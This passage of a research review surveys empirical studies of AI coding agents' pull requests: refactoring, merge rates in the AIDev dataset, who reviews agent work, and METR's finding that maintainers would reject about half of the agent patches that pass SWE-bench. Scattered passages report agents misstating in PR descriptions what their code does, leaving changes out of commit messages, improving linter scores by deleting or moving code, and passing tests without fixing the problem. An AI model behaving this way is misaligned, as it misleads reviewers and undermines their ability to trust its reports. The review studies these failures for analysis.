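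Wyrich and colleagues suggest that the delay came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible for something when other people could also do it. Six of the nine students in the final interviews relied on a few teammates to do most of the reviewing. A student who needed a review could ask someone, which the bot could not. Students still had trouble finding reviewers for their own work, and some were afraid of breaking the main version of the code by merging anything. Dislike of the bot doesn't explain the delay, because all nine students wanted to use it in a future project. One pointed out that "People also make mistakes sometimes", and the students generally said they were no more critical of the bot than of each other.

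The students most often suggested making particular people responsible for the bot's PRs. They also worried that after a long series of harmless changes, the bot might propose a risky one that nobody would review closely. A team of professionals might behave differently, and interviewees' accounts of their own fairness are weak evidence that they are fair.

In an earlier experiment cited by Wyrich and colleagues, Marcilio and colleagues generated similar fixes automatically but submitted them by hand and answered the reviewers themselves. They sent 38 PRs to 12 projects that had already expressed interest, and maintainers accepted 84% of them.

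### What coding agents refactor

Language-model agents can attempt any refactoring that a developer can describe. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14,998 agent commits, nearly 90% of them by Codex, from 1,613 Java projects. In 26.1% of the commits, the agent refactored code and said so in the commit message. Many other commits contained refactoring that the agent did not mention, and these accounted for 36.6% of all individual refactoring steps. An agent fixing a bug may also rename some variables, for example, and the reviewer then has to check both changes.

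The agents' mix of refactoring operations was close to what earlier research had found for people. Changes inside a method, such as renaming a variable, made up 27.6% of the agents' refactoring and 24.4% of people's. Changes to the outward form of methods and classes, such as moving a class, made up 52.4% of the agents' refactoring and 54.9% of people's. But agents renamed variables more than twice as often as people did.

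Agents and people differed more in their stated purposes. Reducing duplicated code was the main purpose of 1.1% of the agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% for people. General maintainability was the main purpose of 52.5% of the agents' commits, compared with 11.7% for people. However, the human figures come from earlier research at Microsoft, while a language model assigned the agents' purposes from commit messages and PR titles. "Maintainability" is also vague enough to cover many other reasons, and it was involved in most of the disagreements between the human annotators in the sample that the researchers checked by hand.

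### How often projects accept it

In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) report merge rates for 2,288 refactoring PRs by agents in popular repositories. They count open PRs as not merged.

| Agent | Refactoring PRs | Merged | Human review comments per PR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 1,413 | 80% | 0.08 |
| Cursor | 111 | 65% | 0.34 |
| Devin | 437 | 57% | 1.04 |
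| Claude Code | 26 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Copilot | 301 | 48% | 1.38 |

Overall, projects merged about 70% of the PRs. Codex's PRs had the highest merge rate and by far the fewest comments. This could mean that its refactoring needed little discussion, or that the people who ran Codex merged most of its PRs themselves.

None of these rates can be compared with a rate for human-written refactoring, so they can't show whether maintainers judge an agent's refactoring more strictly than a person's. The nearest comparison is by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged Claude Code PRs somewhat less often than PRs the same people had written without it. That comparison covers all kinds of work, and refactoring made up more of the Claude Code PRs (24.9%) than of the others (14.9%).

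*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming, 2026) covers 438 PRs. Projects had merged 322 and closed 84 without merging them, an acceptance rate of 79% among decided PRs. Most of the closed PRs had no comment giving a reason. In one that did, the maintainer wrote that the PR had been "simply a test of Copilot AI".

### Whether the code gets better

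Merged refactoring often barely changes measured code quality. Horikawa and colleagues counted code smells before and after each refactoring commit and found a median change of zero. Operations that reorganise code, such as moving part of a long method into a new one, had a larger effect, shortening the affected class by a median of about 15 lines. Some of those lines may have moved to another class, because the study measured individual classes rather than whole projects.

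Almukhtar and colleagues ran Pylint, a program that warns about style problems and likely errors in Python code, on 2,528 files that agents had refactored. The number of warnings rose in 24% of the files and fell in 20%. Of the 239 merged PRs with usable results, 129 introduced at least one new warning, though 73 of these also removed old ones. Many warnings are about trivial matters such as long lines, so a maintainer could reasonably ignore them.

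Fewer warnings do not always mean better code either. The researchers examined 100 cases in which agents had removed an especially large number of warnings from Pylint or a similar security checker. The most common operation was deleting code, which may or may not have served a purpose. Moving a method to another file can move the warning with it, so the measurement can improve while the problem remains, as with an overfitting patch.

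Refactoring can also break code elsewhere. If an agent renames a function, every program that calls it by the old name stops working. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched Python PRs for changes of this sort. In refactoring PRs, 6.72% of the files changed by agents contained one, compared with 4.36% of the files changed by people. Across all the tasks studied, agents had the lower rate, 3.45% compared with 7.40% for people. The researchers counted every such change as potentially breaking, even if nobody uses the function, so the real damage is probably smaller.

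*SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026) found that in large refactorings, agents usually edited the central files correctly but did not update everything that depended on them, such as calls in other files, configuration and tests. It examined Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 most closely, and newer models have since replaced both.

Better instructions can lead agents to make more ambitious changes, with some risk. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent refactor 24,620 short programs from coding contests twice, once using its own judgement and once with a tool that reported code smells and scored the code's health. A refactoring counted as effective if it raised the health score and the program still passed its tests, which were hidden from the agent. The tool raised the share of effective refactorings by 21 to 26 percentage points. But it lowered the share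 on the least healthy code, because more of the refactored programs failed their tests.

The agent worked toward the same score the researchers used to judge it, so part of the gain may reflect skill at satisfying the tool. One of the researchers works for the company that sells the tool, and the model was small.

Asking for more refactoring is not a substitute for such guidance. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that when users repeated the request, agents added more code than they removed and sometimes undid their own earlier edits.

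### Which of the old obstacles remain

Producing an acceptable patch is no longer the main difficulty. Repairnator needed 6,173 failures to get five patches merged, while Codex alone had more than 1,100 refactoring PRs merged in popular repositories within a few months. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected bug fixes and found that only 5.6% were rejected because they were incorrect. The most common reasons concerned relevance, such as another PR having already dealt with the issue.

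Coding agents can also revise their work in response to reviewers, as they did in some of the merged PRs that Peralta and colleagues read. Repairnator could not proceed when an owner asked for changes, and Refactoring-Bot accepted only a fixed set of commands.

Bots' explanations of their changes have improved less than this suggests. One of the students wanted Refactoring-Bot to explain why it had made a particular change, and agents now do this at length. But *Who Finishes the Job?* cites evidence that agents' PR descriptions occasionally misstate what the code change does. Rahman and colleagues used a classifier to check whether commit messages described both the change and the reason for it. For refactoring, 49% of Codex's messages and 63% of Devin's did.

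The submitter's identity still matters, though its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the work itself. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared 40,214 PRs by people and agents and found that attributes of the submitter dominated the outcome for both. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) distinguishes disclosed agents from undisclosed ones, which comes closer to the comparison that Repairnator's team never made.

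The biggest change since Refactoring-Bot is in who owns a bot's PR. Nobody in the student team had asked for Refactoring-Bot's changes, so nobody in particular had to deal with them. A coding agent usually has an operator who wants the result, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that this operator is most often the only person who examines the agent's PR. When the decision falls to somebody else, the PR can again be left with nobody dealing with it. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Ehsani and colleagues studied rejected agent PRs and found that one of the main causes was reviewers abandoning them.

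Some experienced developers let agents edit their code but decide for themselves what needs editing. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) analyses practitioners' written accounts of their work. One of them, Steinberger, leaves all his refactoring to agents, including removing duplicated and unused code, yet still spends about 20% of his time on it. Another, Hashimoto, restructures code by hand and then has the agent update everything that depends on it.

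## Coding agents on GitHub: the AIDev studies

Most published acceptance rates for coding agents come from one dataset, AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) presented it as the first large collection of PRs by coding agents, and dozens of papers have used it since. These papers often report different rates for the same agent, sometimes from the same PRs.

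### How AIDev finds agent pull requests

GitHub has no general label for PRs that an agent wrote, so Li and colleagues searched for the traces that five agents leave. Codex, Copilot and Cursor use branches (separate working versions of the code) whose names begin with `codex/`, `copilot/` or `cursor/`. Devin opens PRs from its own bot account. Claude Code adds "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to its work. The search ran up to June 22, 2025, and found 456,535 PRs in 61,453 repositories. Codex accounted for 90% of the PRs, although it had come out only five weeks earlier.

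The next version, which Yoshioka and colleagues date to November 2025, contains 932,791 PRs, twice as many as the previous version, from a collection period only about six weeks longer. By October 2026 there was a fourth version with 2.7 million PRs, which *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) cites.

Most follow-up studies use a curated part of the November version, which contains 33,596 PRs from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. (GitHub users star a repository to bookmark it, so stars are a rough measure of popularity.) For these PRs, the dataset also includes reviews, comments and task-type labels assigned by a language model. The PRs all date from December 2024 to July 2025, so papers published in 2026 mostly describe the agents of mid-2025.

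AIDev misses all work in private repositories, as well as agent PRs that carry none of these markers, for instance because a developer renamed the branch or deleted the signature. Its early coverage of Claude Code looks especially thin. Watanabe and colleagues searched for a different phrase, "Generated with Claude Code", and found 797 PRs from about nine weeks in repositories with at least 10 stars. Li and colleagues searched 17 weeks with no minimum number of stars, yet found only 1,509.

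Some of the agents' work also ended up in the human comparison group. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) removed 1,044 of the 6,618 PRs in AIDev's human sample, nearly one in six, because bots or agents had written them. Nobody has worked out how much removing them changes the human acceptance rate.

### Agents and people in popular repositories

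Li and colleagues compared acceptance rates in repositories with at least 500 stars. They divided merged PRs by all PRs, including open ones. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Author | PRs | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open | Merged, of decided PRs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 6,618 | 76.8% | 16.1% | 7.1% | 83% |
| Codex | 2,686 | 65.3% | 21.3% | 13.4% | 75% |
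| Claude Code | 101 | 52.5% | 32.7% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Cursor | 144 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 71% |
| Devin | 2,729 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.7% | 50% |
| Copilot | 1,462 | 38.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 54% |

Every agent had a lower acceptance rate than people whether or not open PRs count as failures, but the order of the agents changes. Copilot is last if open PRs count and ahead of Devin if they don't. Copilot's PRs in AIDev start in mid-May 2025, about a month before the search ended, so reviewers had little time to decide on many of them.

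Li and colleagues contrast these rates with scores of more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified at the time and argue that the difference raises questions about how well such evaluations reflect real projects. But the gap is smaller than it looks, because people got only 77% of their own PRs merged by the same count. An agent as good as the usual contributors would have had nearly a quarter of its PRs unmerged.

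### Why studies of the same data disagree

The follow-up studies differed in which PRs they included and how they averaged them. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, kept only 7,156 closed PRs, which were in repositories with permissive licences and had a review or comment from someone other than the creator. Peralta and colleagues kept closed PRs from repositories with at least 500 stars. The Ehsani and Rahman teams used all or nearly all of the 33,596 PRs in the curated subset.

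| Agent | Li and colleagues | Ehsani and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Peralta and colleagues | Pinna and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex | 65% | 83% | 83% | 71% | 78% |
| Cursor | 51% | 65% | 67% | 71% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 53% | 59% | 66% | 61% | 72% |
| Devin | 49% | 54% | 55% | 54% | 62% |
| Copilot | 38% | 43% | 45% | 59% | 68% |

Two studies of the same PRs report different acceptance rates for Claude Code because they calculate the average differently. Ehsani and colleagues divided its merged PRs by all its PRs, which gave 59%. Rahman and colleagues calculated a rate for each type of task and took the plain average of those rates, which gave 66%, so Claude Code's eight PRs on build settings (88% accepted) counted as much as its 250 PRs for new features (57% accepted).

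Excluding open PRs changes the merge rate most for Copilot. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* covers 8,106 bug-fix PRs from the curated subset. Projects had merged 42.4% of Copilot's and 42.9% of Devin's, but 435 of Copilot's were still open, compared with 38 of Devin's. Without the open PRs, the merge rate is 54% for Copilot and 44% for Devin.

Devin has so few open PRs partly because neglected ones get closed. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes one that closed after Devin commented that it was closing the PR for inactivity. Of the 50 closed Devin fixes examined in the bug-fix study, 27 were closed for inactivity. Neglected Copilot PRs are more likely to stay open. Excluding open PRs therefore removes much of Copilot's neglected work from the calculation but keeps Devin's. Counting open PRs as unmerged once they are old enough is probably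 a fairer way to compare these two agents.

The star threshold has the largest effect on Codex. Its acceptance rate falls from 83% in the curated subset to 71% in Peralta and colleagues' sample, even though leaving out open PRs should have raised it. Only 3,989 of Codex's 21,799 PRs are in that sample. Most of its work was in projects with fewer than 500 stars, which seem to accept its PRs more readily. A study cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* also found that agents' PRs are merged less often in more popular repositories.

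Counting only PRs that somebody else reviewed or commented on lowers Codex's acceptance rate and raises Copilot's. Codex's PRs often get merged without any comment, and the requirement excludes these merges. In the curated subset, projects merged 84% of its PRs that add or change tests, but only 59.6% of the reviewed ones in Pinna and colleagues' sample. For Copilot, the requirement seems to exclude mainly PRs that nobody dealt with, which would explain why its rate rises to 68%.

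### Documentation, features and fixes

All five agents got documentation merged more often than new features. Ehsani and colleagues found that projects merged 84% of the agents' documentation PRs, 79% of their changes to CI, 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. The same pattern shows within single agents in the rates from Rahman and colleagues:

| Task | Codex | Cursor | Claude Code | Devin | Copilot |
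|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Documentation | 92% | 74% | 75% | 71% | 61% |
| New features | 81% | 60% | 57% | 54% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 82% | 68% | 57% | 43% | 42% |
| Performance | 68% | 46% | 67% | 35% | 27% |

Claude Code's acceptance rate for performance PRs is based on only three PRs. Documentation may do well because a mistake in it can't break the program, and Li and colleagues suggest that reviewers may also have more confidence in text written by AI. In their sample, 88.6% of Codex's documentation PRs were merged, compared with 76.5% of people's. Claude Code's rate was also higher than people's, at 85.7%, but the sample includes only 14 of its documentation PRs.

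Pinna and colleagues warn that an agent that mostly writes documentation will look better than an equally good agent given harder work, so they compared agents separately for each type of task. After they corrected for the number of tests, only six of 64 comparisons showed a clear difference, five of them on bug fixes. Devin had the lowest acceptance rate for bug fixes, at 45.6%, compared with 83.0% for Codex.

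But differences in task mix do not explain the largest gap in the curated subset, which is between Codex and Copilot. Bug fixes did make up 40% of Copilot's PRs and only 20% of Codex's. But if Copilot had had Codex's mix of tasks and kept its own acceptance rate for each, its overall rate would still be about 43%. Nearly half of Codex's PRs were new features, and Copilot's acceptance rate was even lower for those than for fixes.

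Pinna and colleagues also found that Devin's acceptance rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to about 80%, though with large swings from week to week. No other agent showed a consistent trend, but they had only 11 to 19 weeks of data, which makes a trend hard to detect.

Devin's acceptance rate rose even as features made up a growing share of its PRs, so easier work doesn't explain the rise. The model may have improved, or its users may have learned which tasks to give it. Devin's average over the whole period understates its later acceptance rate. From May 19 to July 30, 2025, when all five agents were active, Devin and Copilot both had an acceptance rate of 68.0%.

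### Claude Code and the people who use it

None of these comparisons holds the developer constant. Watanabe and colleagues held it constant by using the matched PRs described earlier, which they collected themselves rather than taking from AIDev. They found that 83.8% of the PRs made with Claude Code were accepted, compared with 91.0% of those made without it.

Their rate is far above the 59% for Claude Code in AIDev's curated subset, mostly because of how they selected PRs. They left out open PRs and included projects with as few as 10 stars. They also dropped 176 Claude Code PRs because they could not find enough PRs that the same person had written in the same project without the agent. This probably removed many newcomers, and projects accept newcomers' PRs less often.

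The Claude Code PRs were also larger, adding a median of 48 lines compared with 24 in the others, and they had longer descriptions, at 355 words compared with 56. In a sample of merged PRs, 40% of the Claude Code ones served more than one purpose, such as adding a feature along with its tests, compared with 12% of the others. Size and scope may therefore explain part of the seven-point gap in acceptance, and a developer could change both by giving the agent smaller tasks.

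Among accepted PRs, those made with Claude Code were handled much like the others. The median time to merge was 1.23 hours with Claude Code and 1.04 hours without, and similar shares were merged without revision. Among the PRs that were revised, the amount of revision did not differ significantly between the two groups. Of the revised Claude Code PRs, 47.7% needed bug fixes, 29.0% documentation changes and 23.4% style changes.

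### Why agent pull requests fail

Several teams have manually reviewed unmerged PRs to find out why they were not merged. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600, 38 of which were no longer available when they were reviewed. The largest group, 228 PRs or 38% of the sample, had closed without meaningful human involvement. Duplicates were the second-largest group, as reported earlier. In 17% of the sample, the change failed the project's builds or tests, and in another 5% the code was incorrect or incomplete. In 4%, maintainers said they did not want the feature. In a regression on the full dataset, each additional failed CI check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

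Technical faults were more common in the bug-fix study, *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, which sorted 326 closed fixes into 12 categories. The most common reason, at 22.1%, was that another PR had already solved the problem. Failing tests followed at 18.1% and incorrect or incomplete fixes at 15.3%. Together with failed builds and deployments, these two technical faults accounted for 39%. Reviewers may have identified faults more often because a bug fix has a clearer standard of success than most changes.

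The main reason fixes were closed also depended on the agent. Failing tests accounted for 50 of Codex's 91 closed fixes but only six of Copilot's 148. Copilot's fixes were most often closed because another PR had already solved the issue, which happened 47 times.

Projects merged 71% of the decided bug fixes. These figures suggest that better code alone could have raised that rate to about 82%, assuming projects would have merged every PR they closed for a technical fault. The other closures had to do with timing, priorities or a lack of attention, which a more capable model would not automatically avoid.

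That estimate could be too low, because some unexplained closures may hide technical faults. Peralta and colleagues found no reason for a third of the closures they read, and Watanabe and colleagues found none for 64.1% of their 92 rejected PRs. Even a long discussion may not reveal why a PR was closed. Peralta and colleagues mention a Copilot PR to Microsoft's Aspire project that was closed unmerged after extensive discussion and many commits and CI runs.

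Open distrust of AI is rare in these records. Only one of the 92 rejections was explicitly for lack of confidence in AI-generated code, and in that case the contributor had doubts about checking Claude's output and withdrew the PR. However, maintainers who distrust agents may close agent PRs without comment, and projects that ban AI contributions should receive few of them.

*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* compared rejected PRs by agents and people and found seven reasons for rejection that occurred only among the agents' PRs. Some agents could not finish a change because they had no access to private data or to another repository. Every PR in the sample rejected for being too large came from an agent, although people can submit oversized changes too. In one case the contributor apologised for the size and promised to split the work into smaller PRs. Work rejected for its size may be merged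 later, but the acceptance rate still counts the original PR as a failure.

### Who reviewed the agents' work

Estimates of how many agent PRs received a review vary widely, even for the same 33,596 PRs. Rahman and colleagues found review comments on 9.4%. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found a formal review on 24.2% and a review or comment from an account other than the author's on 39.7%. Duma and colleagues' estimate was 38.6%.

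Many of the reviewers were AI systems, such as CodeRabbit or Copilot's reviewing bot. Duma and colleagues found that 58.8% of the reviewed PRs had reviews only from agents. Of all the PRs, 5,350 (15.9%) showed some trace of human involvement. But Peralta and colleagues describe the 9,799 PRs in their smaller sample as human-reviewed, so the two teams must define human review differently.

If people reviewed each other's PRs much more often, the low share would suggest that they neglect agents' work in particular. Duma and colleagues checked whether they do, using 9,616 PRs by agents and 5,574 by people from repositories that had both.

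| | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recorded review of any kind | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| Of the reviewed PRs: only agents reviewed | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Of the reviewed PRs: only people reviewed | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Of the reviewed PRs: both reviewed | 34.29% | 21.86% |
| A person took part, of all PRs | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in almost exactly the same share of agent and human PRs. A much smaller share of agent PRs had only human reviewers, mainly because an AI reviewer was usually also present. AI review had also become normal for human PRs in these projects, where over half of the reviewed human PRs had no human reviewer.

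On agents' PRs, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an agent, such as telling Copilot to fix something, compared with 1.6% on human PRs. If these instructions and commands to other automated tools are excluded, people wrote 0.43 comments per agent PR and 0.74 per human PR. These counts still include short remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). Someone may read the code carefully before giving an instruction, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people read agents' work less closely.

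AI reviewers may also miss the same errors as the agents they check. In the popular repositories Li and colleagues studied, Copilot's reviewing bot wrote 91.0% of bot reviews on Copilot's PRs, and Cursor's bot wrote 53.8% of those on Cursor's PRs.

All of these figures count only activity recorded on GitHub. Duma and colleagues point out that a maintainer can inspect a change without commenting, but they had to classify every PR without comments as unreviewed. In Yoshioka and colleagues' analysis, the submitter merged 78% of the agents' merged PRs, compared with 58% of people's, which means many of the agents' PRs may have had no third-party approval.

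Merge speed gives some further evidence. Russo found that 57.7% of the agents' merged PRs were merged within six minutes of being opened. In repositories with both agent and human PRs, people or bots merged 9.6% of the agents' PRs within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human PRs. Two minutes may be enough to read a small change, but it is too short for a large one. When a large change was merged that quickly, either someone had read the code beforehand or nobody read it before the merge.

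Reviewers also stepped in far more often for some agents than for others. Among the merged PRs that Peralta and colleagues read, a reviewer's feedback or commits had changed 29 of Copilot's 49 but only one of Codex's 167. The reviewers usually dealt with missing tests, CI settings or the project's conventions, and less often with the code's main function.

### What a ranking of agents mixes together

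Codex ranks first or nearly first in all the AIDev studies, but its rank doesn't measure how good its code is. Codex also dominates any average across agents. Without it, the merge rate for the curated subset falls from 71.5% to 51%, based on counts from Ehsani and colleagues.

The dominance of one agent can even reverse a result. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) found that agents' PRs had a merge rate of 55.6% when their commit messages included a line naming a co-author and 77.5% when they did not. But Codex, which had a high merge rate, used the line in only 1.2% of its PRs. Among the other agents' PRs, those with the line had a merge rate 23.7 percentage points higher than those without it.

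The agents also differ in how they receive work and when they open a PR. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that maintainers assign Copilot an issue, which it tries to solve in a PR, while developers can give Devin work through Slack or a website. Copilot opens its PR before it has finished, so a failed attempt remains on record. A developer who runs Claude Code on their own computer can discard a failed attempt before anyone else sees it. Two agents that fail equally often can therefore have quite different acceptance rates.

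The agents also mostly worked in different projects. According to Russo, only 8.3% of the repositories in the curated subset received PRs from two or more of the five agents, so agents can rarely be compared within the same repository. Using a statistical model, Russo estimated that about a quarter of the variation in rejection lies between repositories, even after controlling for the agent, the task, the size of the change and the popularity of the repository.

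Across the same 280 repositories, the tendency to reject a PR also varied more for agents' PRs than for human ones, with 2.4 times the variance between repositories. Some of this difference may come from who ran the agents, since owners or members of the project had started 43.8% of the agents' PRs but written only 27.8% of the human ones. But when Russo added the person's role to the model, it accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in rejection between repositories.

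A few heavy users can also affect the rates. Li and colleagues found a developer who submitted 164 agent PRs in three days, after submitting 176 without an agent in three years. If that developer merges their own work, the acceptance rate includes 164 decisions made by one person.

Newer figures have the same problems. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), an online tracker, gives merge rates as of June 2026 for PRs old enough to have been decided. Among the five agents in AIDev, Claude Code has the highest rate at 91.5%, followed by Codex (87.1%), Copilot (80.5%), Cursor (66.4%) and Devin (61.3%). For Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, these are higher than any of the overall rates from 2025, while Cursor and Devin are within their 2025 range. However, the tracker covers different repositories, and Amplifying warns that some of its counts can change by 30 to 40% from one run to the next.

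Acceptance rates calculated from the study of co-author lines, published in November 2026, are about 65% for Claude Code and 51% for Copilot. The two 2026 sources differ by more than 25 percentage points on both agents. It will be hard to tell how much of the apparent rise for these agents is real until someone applies one method to PRs from both years.

Amplifying also checked 230 merged PRs from repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 stars, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. Claude Code had the highest merge rate and the lowest share of human review, 33.3%. Google's Jules also had a low share of human review, 37.5%, but projects merged only 43.3% of all its PRs. Because the 230 PRs were divided among six agents, the human-review shares for single agents could easily be off by 15 percentage points.

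A better test of quality is whether projects keep the code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged PRs for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's PRs about half as often as people's and Devin's about 1.3 times as often, while the other three agents' rates did not differ clearly from people's. The low revert rate for Codex's quickly merged PRs is some evidence that its high acceptance rate reflects usable code, though a project that merges changes without reading them may also be slow to notice their faults.

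## Maintainers judging patches that passed SWE-bench

In March 2026 METR published a study that asked open-source maintainers whether they would merge patches that agents had written for their projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where hidden tests decide whether a patch is correct. Their answers show more directly how often a patch that passes the tests would satisfy a maintainer. Acceptance rates on GitHub can't show this, because they depend on who ran the agent, which tasks they gave it and who merged the result.

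### How the review worked

METR recruited four active maintainers: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The research group Epoch AI had generated the patches with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed leftover debugging files and submitted each patch as a PR to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue.

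The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed and served as a check on the automated grader. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR told them that some patches were human-written, but not which ones. A reviewer could still have guessed from the style of the code or remembered a patch.

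The maintainers either accepted each PR or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable. METR asked them to apply their usual standards, with two exceptions. They reviewed without CI, which would not run on such old versions of the code, though they knew the patches had passed automated tests. They also ignored missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

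Ignoring missing tests favours the agents. The effect of working without CI is harder to predict, because a reviewer who can't run the checks may reject a sound patch on suspicion or miss a failure that CI would have caught. The decisions were also hypothetical, so no reviewer had to maintain the code afterwards.

### A third of the human patches failed too

The maintainers accepted only 32 of the 47 human patches (about 68%), although their own projects had merged all of them. They still rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a mergeable PR on average, and about 85% of them as at least 80% of the way there. Whether a nearly mergeable patch is accepted seems to depend largely on who reviews it. Standards may also have changed, since half of the benchmark's issues date from 2020 or earlier, according to Brand and Denain.

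METR used the 68% as a baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 34/68, or 50%. The automated scores stay the same, because all the human patches pass the tests.

This adjustment assumes that every human patch was good, that reviewers accept good patches 68% of the time whoever wrote them, and that they never accept a bad one. Suppose instead that they let through 10% of bad patches. If g is the share of the model's patches that are good, then

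0.68g + 0.10(1 − g) = 0.34

and g is about 41%, not 50%. An error in the other direction is possible too. If reviewers recognised some of the human patches and accepted them for that reason, the real baseline is below 68% and the models deserve higher scores.

The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%. METR's published error margins don't include this uncertainty.

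### The gap between tests and maintainers

On average, the share of tasks on which a model passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share on which maintainers would have merged its patch. The adjustment reduced the gap to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

Together, the two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted its patches on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the passing patches, or 58% after the adjustment. According to METR's summary, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

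These figures count every patch that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. Among the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, the grader had wrongly rejected valid work on only one issue, which mostly supports this assumption. Correcting for such errors barely changed the results.

Fussiness about details explains only part of the gap. When METR counted a passing patch as mergeable if it was more than 80% of the way there, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

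### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches had poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the issue but broke something else. The most serious failures were in core functionality, where the patch passed the tests but did not properly solve the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to such basic errors.

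Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core faults in its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because the patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

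METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
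| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR estimates that the tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon roughly sevenfold, but the exact horizons in minutes are uncertain. According to Brand and Denain, annotators put 39% of the benchmark's tasks at under 15 minutes and another 52% at 15 minutes to an hour, so there is little data to distinguish a two-minute horizon from an eight-minute one.

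GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests almost equally often, but maintainers found clearly more quality problems in GPT-5's patches.

### Did mergeable code improve more slowly?

The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but METR considers this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 and includes zero. Without GPT-5, which was not the top model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The difference also varied by project. Compared with the pass rate, the merge rate rose over 20 points a year more slowly in Sphinx and pytest, but 12.1 points a year faster in scikit-learn.

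Passing patches were about as likely to satisfy a maintainer at the end of the period as at the beginning, so the difference, even if real, doesn't mean that newer models were learning to pass tests at the expense of quality. METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends imply that the pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the unadjusted merge rate by about 12.5. If maintainers had accepted a constant 39% of passing patches, the merge rate would have risen by only 11 points a year.

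Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further, concluding from the same data that models had not improved at programming for over a year. The blogger compared three descriptions of the merge rates: a rising line, a single step up around the end of 2024, and a flat line. He tested each by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the description to the rest, and measuring the squared error in predicting the omitted model's merge rate. The flat line had the smallest average error (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the rising line (0.0129).

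Converted back into merge rates, these are typical errors of 10, 10.8 and 11.4 points, which are nearly the same. The flat line scored best, but it would mean no progress since mid-2024, and METR found a large improvement between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. With only five models, a test like this tends to favour the simplest description whether or not it is true.

### The 2025 pilot

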